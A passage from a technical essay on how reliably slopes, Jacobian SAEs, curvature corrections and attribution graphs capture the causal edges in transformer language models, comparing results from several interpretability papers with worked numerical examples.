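Subtracting 1 is also a fairly mild test, since it lowers a latent with the median value by only 40 percent. One in ten response curves has a jump somewhere in the range, and removing the latent completely would cross more of those jumps.

### Why a small miss rate can matter

Most pairs in a sparse Jacobian match because they have both a small slope and a small effect, so a match rate of 97.7 percent doesn't show whether the graph is complete. The share of all large effects that the slopes miss would show that.

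As an illustration, assume that 5 percent of pairs have large slopes and that these slopes are all accurate. Add the 2.1 percent of pairs that are missed edges. Large effects then occur in 7.1 percent of pairs, and the slopes miss 2.1 of those 7.1, or about 30 percent. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed share of pairs with large slopes | Share of large effects missed |
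|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 68% |

The same miss rate matters more when the Jacobian is sparser. With 1,024 active pairs, a miss rate of 2.1 percent means about 21 missed edges per token. A graph that shows only ten or twenty strong edges for a token could therefore be missing as many as it shows.

Slopes below the cutoff can also add up. Suppose that all 32 active inputs have slopes just under 0.01 for some output latent, so a count with that cutoff gives it no edges. If every input drops from 2.5 to zero, the output can change by about 32 × 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.8. That is not negligible, since an output latent that responds to parts of German names in one of the paper's examples peaks at only 0.56 on a passage. This is the worst case, in which all the slopes have the same sign. With random signs, the typical total would be about 0.14. The full Jacobian predicts the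 change of 0.8 correctly, so the error comes from discarding the small entries and treating the rest as the whole graph, not from nonlinearity.

### Joint changes and inactive latents

Both tests move one latent at a time, but a function can be linear in each input separately without being linear overall. For example, y = x₁ · x₂ is a straight line in either input when the other is fixed, so every sweep would count as linear. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0, both sweeps are flat, but raising both inputs to 2 takes y from 0 to 4. One-at-a-time sweeps also fail on redundant inputs, where either of two latents is enough to keep the output on.

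Li's experiments give some idea of how much joint changes matter. He corrected for the TopK step by using the slopes to predict the score of every latent, including inactive ones, and then selecting the top k again. He proved that this prediction is exact whenever the block is linear along the change, so any remaining error comes from curvature. On SAEs he trained with k = 32, the median error was 0.05 for removing one latent, 0.29 for removing two together and 0.46 for removing sixteen. Averaging the slopes at several points along the change reduced the error to 0.0043 or less, so the error came from using slopes at a single point. Li tested a transformer block, which contains attention and normalization as well as an MLP, and an MLP alone may be closer to linear. Nobody has reported the same measurement for a Jacobian SAE.

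The sampled pairs also exclude output latents that are off at the start, so the test can detect a latent switching off but not one switching on. In Li's experiments on public SAEs, when the set of active latents changed, latents that switched on accounted for 33 to 39 percent of the squared change, and latents that switched either on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent. This helps explain why Li found large errors while Farnik and colleagues found a high match rate. They count pairs, nearly all of which barely change, while he measures the total change, most of which comes from a few jumps.

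These jumps may matter much less for the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted latents into Pythia-70M and tested subject-verb agreement. The plain slopes predicted the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms with an average error of 0.146. Selecting the latents again raised the error to 0.285, which is worse than predicting no change at all (0.237). The latents that switch on or off decode to a larger change than the model itself makes, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. On this one task, slopes that missed most of the change in the latents still predicted the output better. A graph that misses an edge between two latents is therefore wrong about the latents, but it has not necessarily missed a mechanism in the model.

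### Whether an edge keeps its slope on other tokens

The sweeps concern per-input sparsity. A fixed sparse graph also requires that the same few edges matter on every token. An appendix to the Jacobian SAE paper contains some evidence on this. For each pair of latents, Farnik and colleagues collected the slopes from every token in 10,000 web documents on which both latents were active. The medians over all pairs were:

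| Layer | Tokens per pair | Average size of the slope | Standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 |

Going by these medians, a typical slope varies between tokens by a quarter to two-fifths of its size, so edges seem to keep roughly the same strength wherever they occur. In a small sample from Pythia-70m, the slopes were also only weakly correlated with the latents' values (around 0.1), as expected if the responses are close to linear.

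This evidence is weaker because half of the pairs in Pythia-160m occurred together on at most two tokens, too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. Those few tokens may also come from nearly identical text. For one pair, three of the twelve strongest examples are product descriptions that differ only in the kind of chocolate egg. The mean number of tokens per pair is between 63 and 179, much higher than the median, so most of the data comes from a minority of common pairs.

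Even stable slopes would not be enough for a fixed sparse graph, because an output latent could still depend on different inputs for different tokens. Ruling this out would require counting the inputs that have a large slope on at least one token, and the table does not include that count.

The medians also show how much the effect of a 0.01 cutoff depends on the model. In Pythia-70m, the typical slope is just below the cutoff, so it is realistic to worry that many slopes near the cutoff add up. In Pythia-410m, the typical slope is about one-fifteenth of the cutoff.

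An informal experiment in 2023 had tested for a fixed graph more directly. The experimenters used ordinary SAEs on either side of the MLP layers in a version of Pythia-70m and fitted a linear map from input latents to output latents, with the same weights for every token. They compared its error with that of a small nonlinear network fitted to the same data. By their criterion, the linear map did about as well as the network for 78 percent of output latents in layer 1 and for 96 to 99 percent in layers 2 to 5.

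They then added a penalty to make the weights sparse, and some of the results were easy to read. For example, one output latent was about 0.26 times a latent for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old" and 0.10 times one for "young". The worst-fitting latents were mostly unusual ones with very high values on the first tokens of a text or on its first punctuation mark.

These weights describe a fixed graph, which token-by-token slopes alone cannot do. However, the fit is correlational. If "former" and "old" tend to be active alongside a third latent that causes the output, the map may give them weight anyway. The criterion for a good fit was also arbitrary, as the experimenters said, and it may be easy to meet for latents that are rarely active, since predicting zero for them is nearly always right.

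### Cutting edges instead of reading slopes

SCALAR, a benchmark built by Fillingham and colleagues, ranks edges by slopes but scores the ranking by ablation. It computes the slopes with integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, using five points along each path, and combines them over 576 sampled inputs. To cut edges, it recomputes each output latent with all of its unconnected inputs set to zero at once. The score is the area under the curve of the change in the model's predictions against the number of edges kept, from 1 to 262,144. A lower score is better.

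This design addresses two of the weaknesses above. It zeroes all the unconnected inputs together, which exposes small effects that add up. It also measures the damage to the model's predictions, which depends much less on scale because stretching a latent does not change those predictions. The ranking still depends on scale because it compares attributions to different output latents, each in its own units.

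The test model was a tiny four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve nonzero weights for the Jacobian penalty and kept the best one for each layer. The last column below shows how a second version of the score changed at those same weights. This version compares against the model with both SAEs inserted, so it mostly reflects the effect of cutting edges rather than poor reconstruction.

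| Layer | Jacobian SAEs against ordinary SAEs, main score | Same comparison, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602% worse | 4% worse |
| 1 | 25% better | 48% better |
| 2 | 10% better | 31% better |
| 3 | 14% worse | 74% worse |

In the two middle layers, pairs trained for small slopes needed fewer edges under ablation. In the last layer they needed more, even though the penalty acted directly on the slopes there too. The much worse result in layer 0 means little, because both scores are very small and most of the difference comes from reconstruction. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may have missed the best penalty weight, or that the outer layers may be harder to make sparse in this way.

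They also report an overall improvement of 8.5 percent. This figure is hard to reconcile with the layer scores in their appendix, which add up to an improvement of about 1 percent.

Making the graph sparser can also make it a worse description of the model. With the strongest penalty, the second score in layer 2 fell by 91 percent, but the main score became more than twice as bad as with ordinary SAEs. A graph with few edges could reproduce what the two SAEs passed on, but this left out too much of what the model does.

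Even with ablations, the result can depend on what the area is divided by. Fillingham and colleagues propose Staircase SAEs, in which later layers reuse the latents of earlier ones. Across transformer blocks, Staircase SAEs were 29 percent worse than ordinary SAEs on the area itself, but 63 percent better after it was divided by the number of possible edges, which is much larger for Staircase SAEs.

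### Gated MLPs and attention

The linearity test covers only GPT-2-style MLPs. Gated MLPs pose no difficulty for the calculation itself. If a layer computes W_down(σ(g) ⊙ u), where g = W_g·x, u = W_u·x and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, the product rule gives

J = W_down · ( diag(σ(g)) · W_u + diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) · W_g )

Shabalin and Piotrowski used this Jacobian for Gemma, and Farnik and colleagues expect their method to be fairly easy to extend to gated layers. It is unclear whether the responses would still be close to linear. A latent that feeds only u produces a straight line in every sweep, whatever the gate's value, so sweeping one latent at a time would be a weaker test for gated layers than for the layers Farnik and colleagues studied. Sweeping two latents together, one feeding the gate and the other feeding u, would show the interaction.

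Attention is harder because it connects every position to every earlier one. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian of one self-attention layer in GPT-2 small would take 2.25 terabytes of memory for a 1,024-token text. They could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks. Even for the MLP, they replaced the model's normalization layers with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, because the Jacobian would otherwise have required too much computation at every training step.

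## Measuring linearization error through many layers

The slopes in a Jacobian SAE span one MLP layer. Attribution patching uses slopes from one component to the model's final output, through every attention, MLP and normalization layer in between, so the effect of a patch at an early layer passes through many nonlinearities. A head's output goes straight to the final layer along the residual stream and also feeds later heads and MLPs. The slope adds up the contributions from all these routes, so a slope near zero may be the sum of two large terms with opposite signs. The interventions also differ, since Farnik and colleagues lowered one latent by 1, whereas a patch replaces a whole activation vector with its value on another prompt.

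### Slope, curvature and remainder

Let M(a) be the output score as a function of the activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch makes to a. The effect of the patch splits into three terms:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The slope term ∇M·δ is the attribution-patching estimate. The curvature term ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of M), measures how the slope begins to change along the patch. The remainder Φ covers everything else. Zhang and Wang build their analysis on this formula and show that |Φ| is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the patch.

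For the one-variable function M(a) = a³, the three terms are 3a²δ, 3aδ² and δ³:

| Start a | Change δ | Slope term | Curvature term | Remainder | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | −2 | −6 | 12 | −8 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slope is accurate when δ = 0.1, but it predicts less than half of the effect when δ = 1. When δ = −2, the slope overstates the effect threefold, and adding the curvature term makes the prediction worse, because −6 + 12 = 6 has the wrong sign. The last row shows an edge that both the slope and the curvature term miss.

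### Early comparisons with real patches

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used slopes to score every edge between a model's attention heads and MLPs, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). They also patched the edges to measure their actual effects on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation. The estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

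The fitted line alone does not support that conclusion. In a simple regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects must have had nearly the same spread. The edges with outlying scores provide better evidence. When the researchers moved these activations gradually towards their patched values, the effect rose quickly and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting slope overestimated the full effect.

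Despite the weak relation, EAP did better on two of three tasks than a search based on real patches at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. So rough estimates can be good enough to pick out the main edges, but they are weaker evidence that the edges left out don't matter.

Syed and colleagues also point out that a graph built from slopes would have no edges if the output score were KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patch, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so all its slopes are zero.

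### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two reasons attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. When they replaced Pythia-12B's activations on a prompt about Barcelona with those from a prompt about Beijing, many of the missed components were queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores, and patching them changed the attention weights a lot.

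The correction combines the query from the other prompt with the original keys and computes the resulting attention weights exactly. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the slope of the output with respect to those weights. It handles keys similarly, and the whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It removes the error from the softmax itself (a factor of about 45 in the earlier calculation) but not the errors from later layers.

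The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.90 through one later layer, for a total of 0.10. If the indirect effect estimated from the slope is 10 percent too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

GradDrop, their remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It averages the absolute values of the L estimates and multiplies by L/(L − 1), because the pass that drops the component's own layer gives an estimate of 0. In a 12-layer model, the component in the example gets 1.00 from the pass that drops the layer carrying its indirect effect, 0 from the pass that drops its own layer, and 0.01 from each of the other ten. Its score is 1.10/11 = 0.10, which happens to equal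 the true total.

If the two effects had cancelled exactly, the score would still have been 0.09, so GradDrop can raise the ranking of components whose total effect is zero. Someone searching for important components will catch this mistake by running a real patch. It may not be a mistake for a claim about sparsity, though, because the direct and indirect routes are both real dependences.

The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that attribution patching had badly missed and GradDrop recovered. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects. Cancellation also tended to depend on the pair of prompts, which made GradDrop less useful for averages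 over many prompts.

### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component, not in the component itself. To test this, they patched the input z to an MLP neuron's activation function f. Across three model families, the curvature of the final output with respect to z was 2 to 66 times the local curvature f″(z), and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750 percent.

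This comparison is weaker than it looks. If G is the function that the rest of the network computes from the neuron's output, the curvature of the final output is

d²M/dz² = G′·f″(z) + G″·f′(z)²

The local correction uses f″(z) but omits the factor G′, so it would have the wrong size even if the rest of the network were linear. G′ also differs between neurons, so omitting it could account for some of the low correlation.

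Zhang and Wang's median errors for different components of Pythia-410M give a more mixed picture:

| What the patch replaces | Median error of the slope | After adding the curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole residual stream at one layer | 45.4% | 13.6% |

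A patch applied after a neuron's activation function passes only through later layers, and the slope is off by about 4 percent. The error is eight times larger when the patch is applied before the activation function, where it also passes through the neuron's own GELU. Most of the error for single neurons therefore seems to arise at the neuron itself. A patch to the residual stream replaces the stream directly, so all of its error must come from later layers.

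The choice of node affects how reliable a slope is. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the activation function because the output is more linear in that value. They also expect gradient estimates to work better for small components than for whole layers.

The slopes for SAE latents closely tracked the latents' measured effects on the output. When Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2, the correlation was at least 0.9996. A few large effects can dominate a correlation, but the result still contrasts sharply with the errors Li found in slopes between two sets of latents. The path from a latent to the model's output contains no second SAE encoder, so no TopK step can switch latents on or off along the way.

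### Correcting for curvature

The Hessian H with respect to a long activation vector is too large to compute in full, but the correction requires only the product Hδ. Zhang and Wang compute the gradient ∇M, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result with respect to a, which gives Hδ. The curvature term is half the dot product of Hδ and δ. This method takes one more backward pass than attribution patching.

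For large patches, they divide δ into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. This shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the cubic example with a = 1 and δ = −2, the predicted effect is 6 with one step and 0 with two. The true effect is −2, so the error falls from 8 to 2.

Their main test covers attention heads. It averages the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, then divides by the range of true effects over all heads. One task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and another requires the model to supply facts.

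| Model and task | Slope only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single step gave more than twice the error of the plain slope. The patches are so large that the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path, as in the third row of the cubic example. Five steps gave a smaller error than the plain slope.

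On the factual prompts, even five steps left most of the error. Integrated gradients can be used to check why, because it gives the exact effect when applied to one head at a time with fine enough steps. With ten steps, it left errors of 40.6 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 63.9 percent in Pythia-410M, almost the same as those left by the five-step correction.

Two methods that both approach the true effect should not level off at the same large error, so much of the remaining error is probably not linearization error. It may arise because the estimates are calculated for a different change from the one the real patches make. If so, the slope's linearization error for Gemma-2-2B is closer to 11 percentage points than to 52.

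In the name task in GPT-2, linearization error can leave an important head out of a circuit. Head L4H11, which detects repeated words, has the 7th largest effect of the model's 144 heads. Its true effect is 0.765, but the slope estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. A circuit made of the 20 highest-scoring heads would therefore leave it out. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so the circuit would include the head, although the estimate is still only about half the true effect.

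### Why the reliability score fails for absent edges

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to predict which estimates to distrust. Their reliability score is

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|

Curvature changes the estimate little when the score is well below 1, but could change the estimate's size or sign when the score is near 1. The first three rows of the cubic example score 0.1, 1 and 2, and L4H11 scores 1.32.

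In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but 64 percent of the flagged components were false alarms. On a standard measure of how well a score separates good cases from bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the overall result was 0.70. Zhang and Wang also sorted components into quarters by the size of the patch or of the true effect. The measure exceeded 0.97 in the upper three quarters for every model, so the weak overall result probably comes from the lowest quarter.

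The score is unreliable for components with tiny effects, which are the ones that a sparse graph leaves out. It divides by the slope estimate, so it grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero. A harmless component with a slope term of 0.000001 and a curvature term of 0.00001 scores 10, far worse than L4H11. In the last row of the cubic example, the score is 0/0.

For an edge that a researcher claims is absent, the useful quantity is a bound on the effect itself:

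|effect| ≤ |∇M·δ| + ½ |δᵀHδ| + L₃‖δ‖³/6

If the right-hand side is below the smallest effect that matters, the edge is negligible for that patch. In the last row of the cubic example, the first two terms are zero and the third is 1, which equals the true effect.

L₃ is difficult to estimate. Zhang and Wang compute the Hessian's action on δ at three points along the patch, which can miss faster changes between them. The resulting bound on the remainder is not guaranteed, and it held in 82 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The bound also requires the Hessian to change gradually, so it does not cover patches that cross a ReLU's kink at zero or a jump in a TopK latent.

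### Patterns in the errors

If errors follow a pattern, a few real patches can correct many estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports three such patterns on GPT-2. Four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error, errors on a given prompt tended to have the same sign, and components with large errors on some prompts tended to have large errors on others.

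Its method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of neurons and adds the median of their errors to the estimate for every neuron it has not patched. It uses the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per MLP layer, Guided-AP with 256 patches per layer had 17 to 26 percent less error than using the same compute to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

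The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of nine settings. Checking a sparse graph by patching its strongest edges may therefore reveal little about the errors among the edges left out.

Errors with the same sign also add up. If each neuron in a layer of about 14,000 had an error of 0.0001, no single estimate would look wrong, but their sum would be off by about 1.4.

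Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, these corrections reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75 to 79 percent without any patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, they raised the error by 52 percent. The researchers suspect selection bias, since they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

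*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested linear predictions in a small transformer trained on sequences from random processes with known hidden states. The experiment treated each of the 32 combinations of layer and token position as a component, changed several at once, and compared the response with the sum of the effects predicted from the slopes. For the larger of two intervention sizes, the slopes reached an R² of 0.818 on held-out interventions, overpredicting the response because it levelled off. Multiplying all the slopes by one fitted factor raised the R² to 0.960, and fitting that factor on eight test interventions was enough to reach 0.948.

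A common factor cannot turn a zero slope into a nonzero one or change the order of the components, so this repair gives little information about missed edges. Four of the 32 components accounted for 98.4 percent of the sum of squared effects, so a method could reach a high R² by getting those four right and the other 28 wrong.

Erramilli proves that slopes and other first-order measurements of single components cannot identify a pure interaction, such as M = a·b when both inputs start at zero. Whether such interactions matter seems to depend on the task. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, a rescaled sum of separate effects reached an R² of 0.983, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it. On the name task in GPT-2, the predictions needed an interaction between heads that copy the right name and heads that suppress it.

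### Averaging or replacing the slope

Integrated gradients is accurate for single components but needs a lot of compute, because it traces a separate path for each one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on models of this size.

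EAP-IG saves compute by moving all components along their paths together, so the number of passes does not depend on the number of components. As Zhang and Wang point out, this changes what the scores measure. In the earlier example M = a·b, with both inputs moving from 0 to 1, patching either input alone has no effect. Along the joint path, the slope in each input rises from 0 to 1, so EAP-IG gives each a score of 0.5. These scores are wrong as estimates of single-patch effects, but they are more informative than single patches about whether the output depends on a and b.

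*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still uses a single backward pass but replaces slopes with coefficients that are less sensitive to local flatness. GELU, for example, is its input x times a probability P(x), and RelP holds P(x) constant and uses it in place of the slope. In the earlier example, x changed from −0.75 to 1.25 and the slope missed an effect of 1.29. P(x) is 0.23 at the starting point, so RelP predicts an effect of 0.45. Like Edin and colleagues' method, RelP holds normalization divisors constant and halves the gradient at multiplicative gates.

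Using RelP instead of slopes raised the correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, on 100 pairs of name prompts. This is an extreme case, and one very wrong estimate can greatly lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, the slopes gave visibly poor estimates for the first MLP layer. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to choose SAE latents for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The resulting circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits chosen with ten-step integrated gradients, and RelP took much less computation. However, RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves out effects that occur through changes in those weights. A graph based on RelP can lack the corresponding edges even when those effects are large.

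GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through the softmax so that self-repair no longer hides the importance of attention scores. Zhang and Wang found that it reduced the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4 to 2.6 percent. But on the heads with the largest effects, they found it significantly worse than plain slopes in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, and on the name task in GPT-2 the error rose from 18.1 to 54.7 percent.

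Part of this disagreement comes from what each method is meant to measure. GIM is meant to show that redundant attention scores matter together. The small slopes are correct for single patches, so a test based on them will score some of GIM's successes as errors. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that GIM serves a different purpose. Their comparison with Kramár and colleagues' method is less informative, because Zhang and Wang reimplemented that method and describe GradDrop differently from the original.

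Estimating individual effects more accurately does not guarantee a better circuit either. Zhang and Wang selected edges with several methods and then tested each resulting circuit as a whole. The five-step correction did better than EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six settings. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on the names task, EAP-IG did best on one score and uncorrected slopes did best on the other.

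### Which errors make a graph look sparser

With a fixed cutoff, underestimating effects removes edges from the graph, and overestimating them adds edges. Saturation, cancelling routes and pure interactions all cause underestimates, as does holding attention weights constant. A response that levels off after a steep start causes overestimates. An error shared by many components can add or remove edges, depending on whether it has the same sign as their true effects.

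When researchers keep a fixed number of edges, they set the graph's sparsity themselves rather than learning it from the estimates, so errors change only which edges they keep. A cutoff relative to the largest estimate is riskier, because an overestimate can make the graph look sparser. Suppose four components have true effects of 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and a researcher keeps everything above 10 percent of the largest. With accurate estimates, the cutoff is 0.1 and all four pass. If the slope overstates only the largest effect, as 3.0, the cutoff rises to 0.3 and only that component passes.

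Averaging over prompts can also remove edges. A component that raises the output by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this in their estimates by taking absolute values before averaging.

Measurements so far do not show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Syed et al. and Erramilli found mainly overestimates, whereas Zhang and Wang report that slopes tend to underestimate the effects of heads with large activations, such as L4H11. The usual accuracy measures, error on the top five heads and R², don't resolve this because both depend mostly on components with large effects. A claim of sparsity depends on the largest true effect among the components with small estimates. Kramár et al. bound this effect statistically by patching random subsets of those components.

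## Reading graphs made linear by freezing parts of the network

A linear function has no linearization error, and researchers can make a network linear for one input by running it, recording the values of some of its nonlinear parts, and treating those values as constants. For example, x² is x · x, and holding the first factor at 3 turns it into 3x. This gives exactly 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. The ordinary tangent at x = 3, which is 6x − 9, comes closer, with 15.

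Freezing preserves the function's value at the traced input but reduces its slope from 6 to 3. It correctly predicts the effect of setting the input to 0, since 3x and x² are both 0 there, while the tangent gives −9. Freezing is therefore better suited to dividing an output among its inputs than to predicting the effect of a small change.

The choice of what to freeze also decides which edges appear. Suppose y = a · b, with a = 2 and b = 3. Freezing a at 2 gives y = 2b, with an edge only from b, while freezing b at 3 gives y = 3a, with an edge only from a. Both reproduce y = 6 exactly, but the original y depends on both inputs, since setting either to zero makes it zero. An exact match at the traced input is therefore no evidence that edges missing from the graph are also absent from the network.

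### Linear equivalents of whole models

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, froze enough of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models to make the whole path from input tokens to predicted output linear. Each operation in these models has the form A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. In a normalization layer A(x) contains the divisor, in attention it contains the attention weights, and in a gated MLP it contains the value of the gate. Golden runs the model, holds every A(x) at the value it took, and computes the Jacobian of what is left. This gives one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token's vector xᵢ, and the model's output vector is

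y = J⁺₀·x₀ + J⁺₁·x₁ + … + J⁺ₖ·xₖ

The sum matched the real output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives a result far from the output, for the same reason that multiplying the slope of x² at 3, which is 6, by 3 gives 18 instead of 9.

Such a small error shows that the arithmetic is correct, but any correct factorization would have an error this small. For a single vector x and output y, even the matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, although it responds to only one direction in the input. Golden's matrices are far more informative because they contain the model's own weights. Golden also finds that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does, but this finding applies to one input at a time, since the matrices differ for every sequence.

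Golden notes that the matrices are accurate only at the traced input, not at nearby inputs. When both inputs to the gated neuron discussed earlier go to 3, its output rises by 8.84, but freezing the gate predicts a fall of 0.54. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. The new title is more accurate, since "locally linear" normally means linear throughout some small region. In the earlier version, Golden argued that nearby inputs matter less for language models because their inputs are separate tokens, not points on a continuum. But even the closest alternative prompts differ by a whole token, which may be a large change.

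In one experiment, Golden computed a middle layer's frozen matrix on the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of unrelated prompts. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B described the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix is useful for steering, but the result also shows how much the matrix depends on the prompt that produced it.

### Attribution graphs

Golden's matrices relate raw activation vectors, which are hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs, whose nodes are latents. Each graph describes a single prompt. To make the graph linear, they replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder and froze most of the other nonlinear parts.

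In their cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents' activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) · a₁ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) · a_ℓ

where E_ℓ is an encoder matrix and the D matrices are decoders. The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model has 10 million latents, of which 88 are active on an average token. With all MLPs replaced by this transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out easy cases.

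The researchers adjust the replacement model for each prompt so that it describes the original model more closely. They add the transcoder's errors back as constants, called error nodes, and fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt.

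Its only remaining nonlinearity is the JumpReLU inside each latent. The value that enters the JumpReLU, called the pre-activation, is a plain sum of the latent's incoming edges. The edge from a source latent s to a target t is

edge = a_s · w_st

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w_st adds up the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. As a made-up example, suppose that a target latent has a threshold of 0.8 and three inputs:

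| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Latent B | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |

The pre-activation is 1.1, so the target is on. If A's activation falls to 1, the pre-activation falls to 0.6 and the target switches off. The edges and the threshold together predict this drop to zero, whereas a slope through the JumpReLU would predict an activation of 0.6.

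The prediction assumes that the error stays at 0.4. A transcoder's real errors depend on its input, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph omits any dependence that runs through the error. One prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its origin.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy near that point, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope as well as its value, while freezing attention and normalization can make the model's slopes wrong even for tiny changes.

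A complete attribution graph isn't sparse, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To make it readable, the researchers score each node by its influence on the output, adding up all the paths that lead there. They use absolute values, so paths with opposite signs don't cancel. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, different settings gave these graphs:

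| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph rather than from error nodes and pruned nodes. The researchers call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. All four graphs describe the same computation, so the size of a pruned graph depends as much on the cutoff as on the network.

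### Testing the graphs against the model

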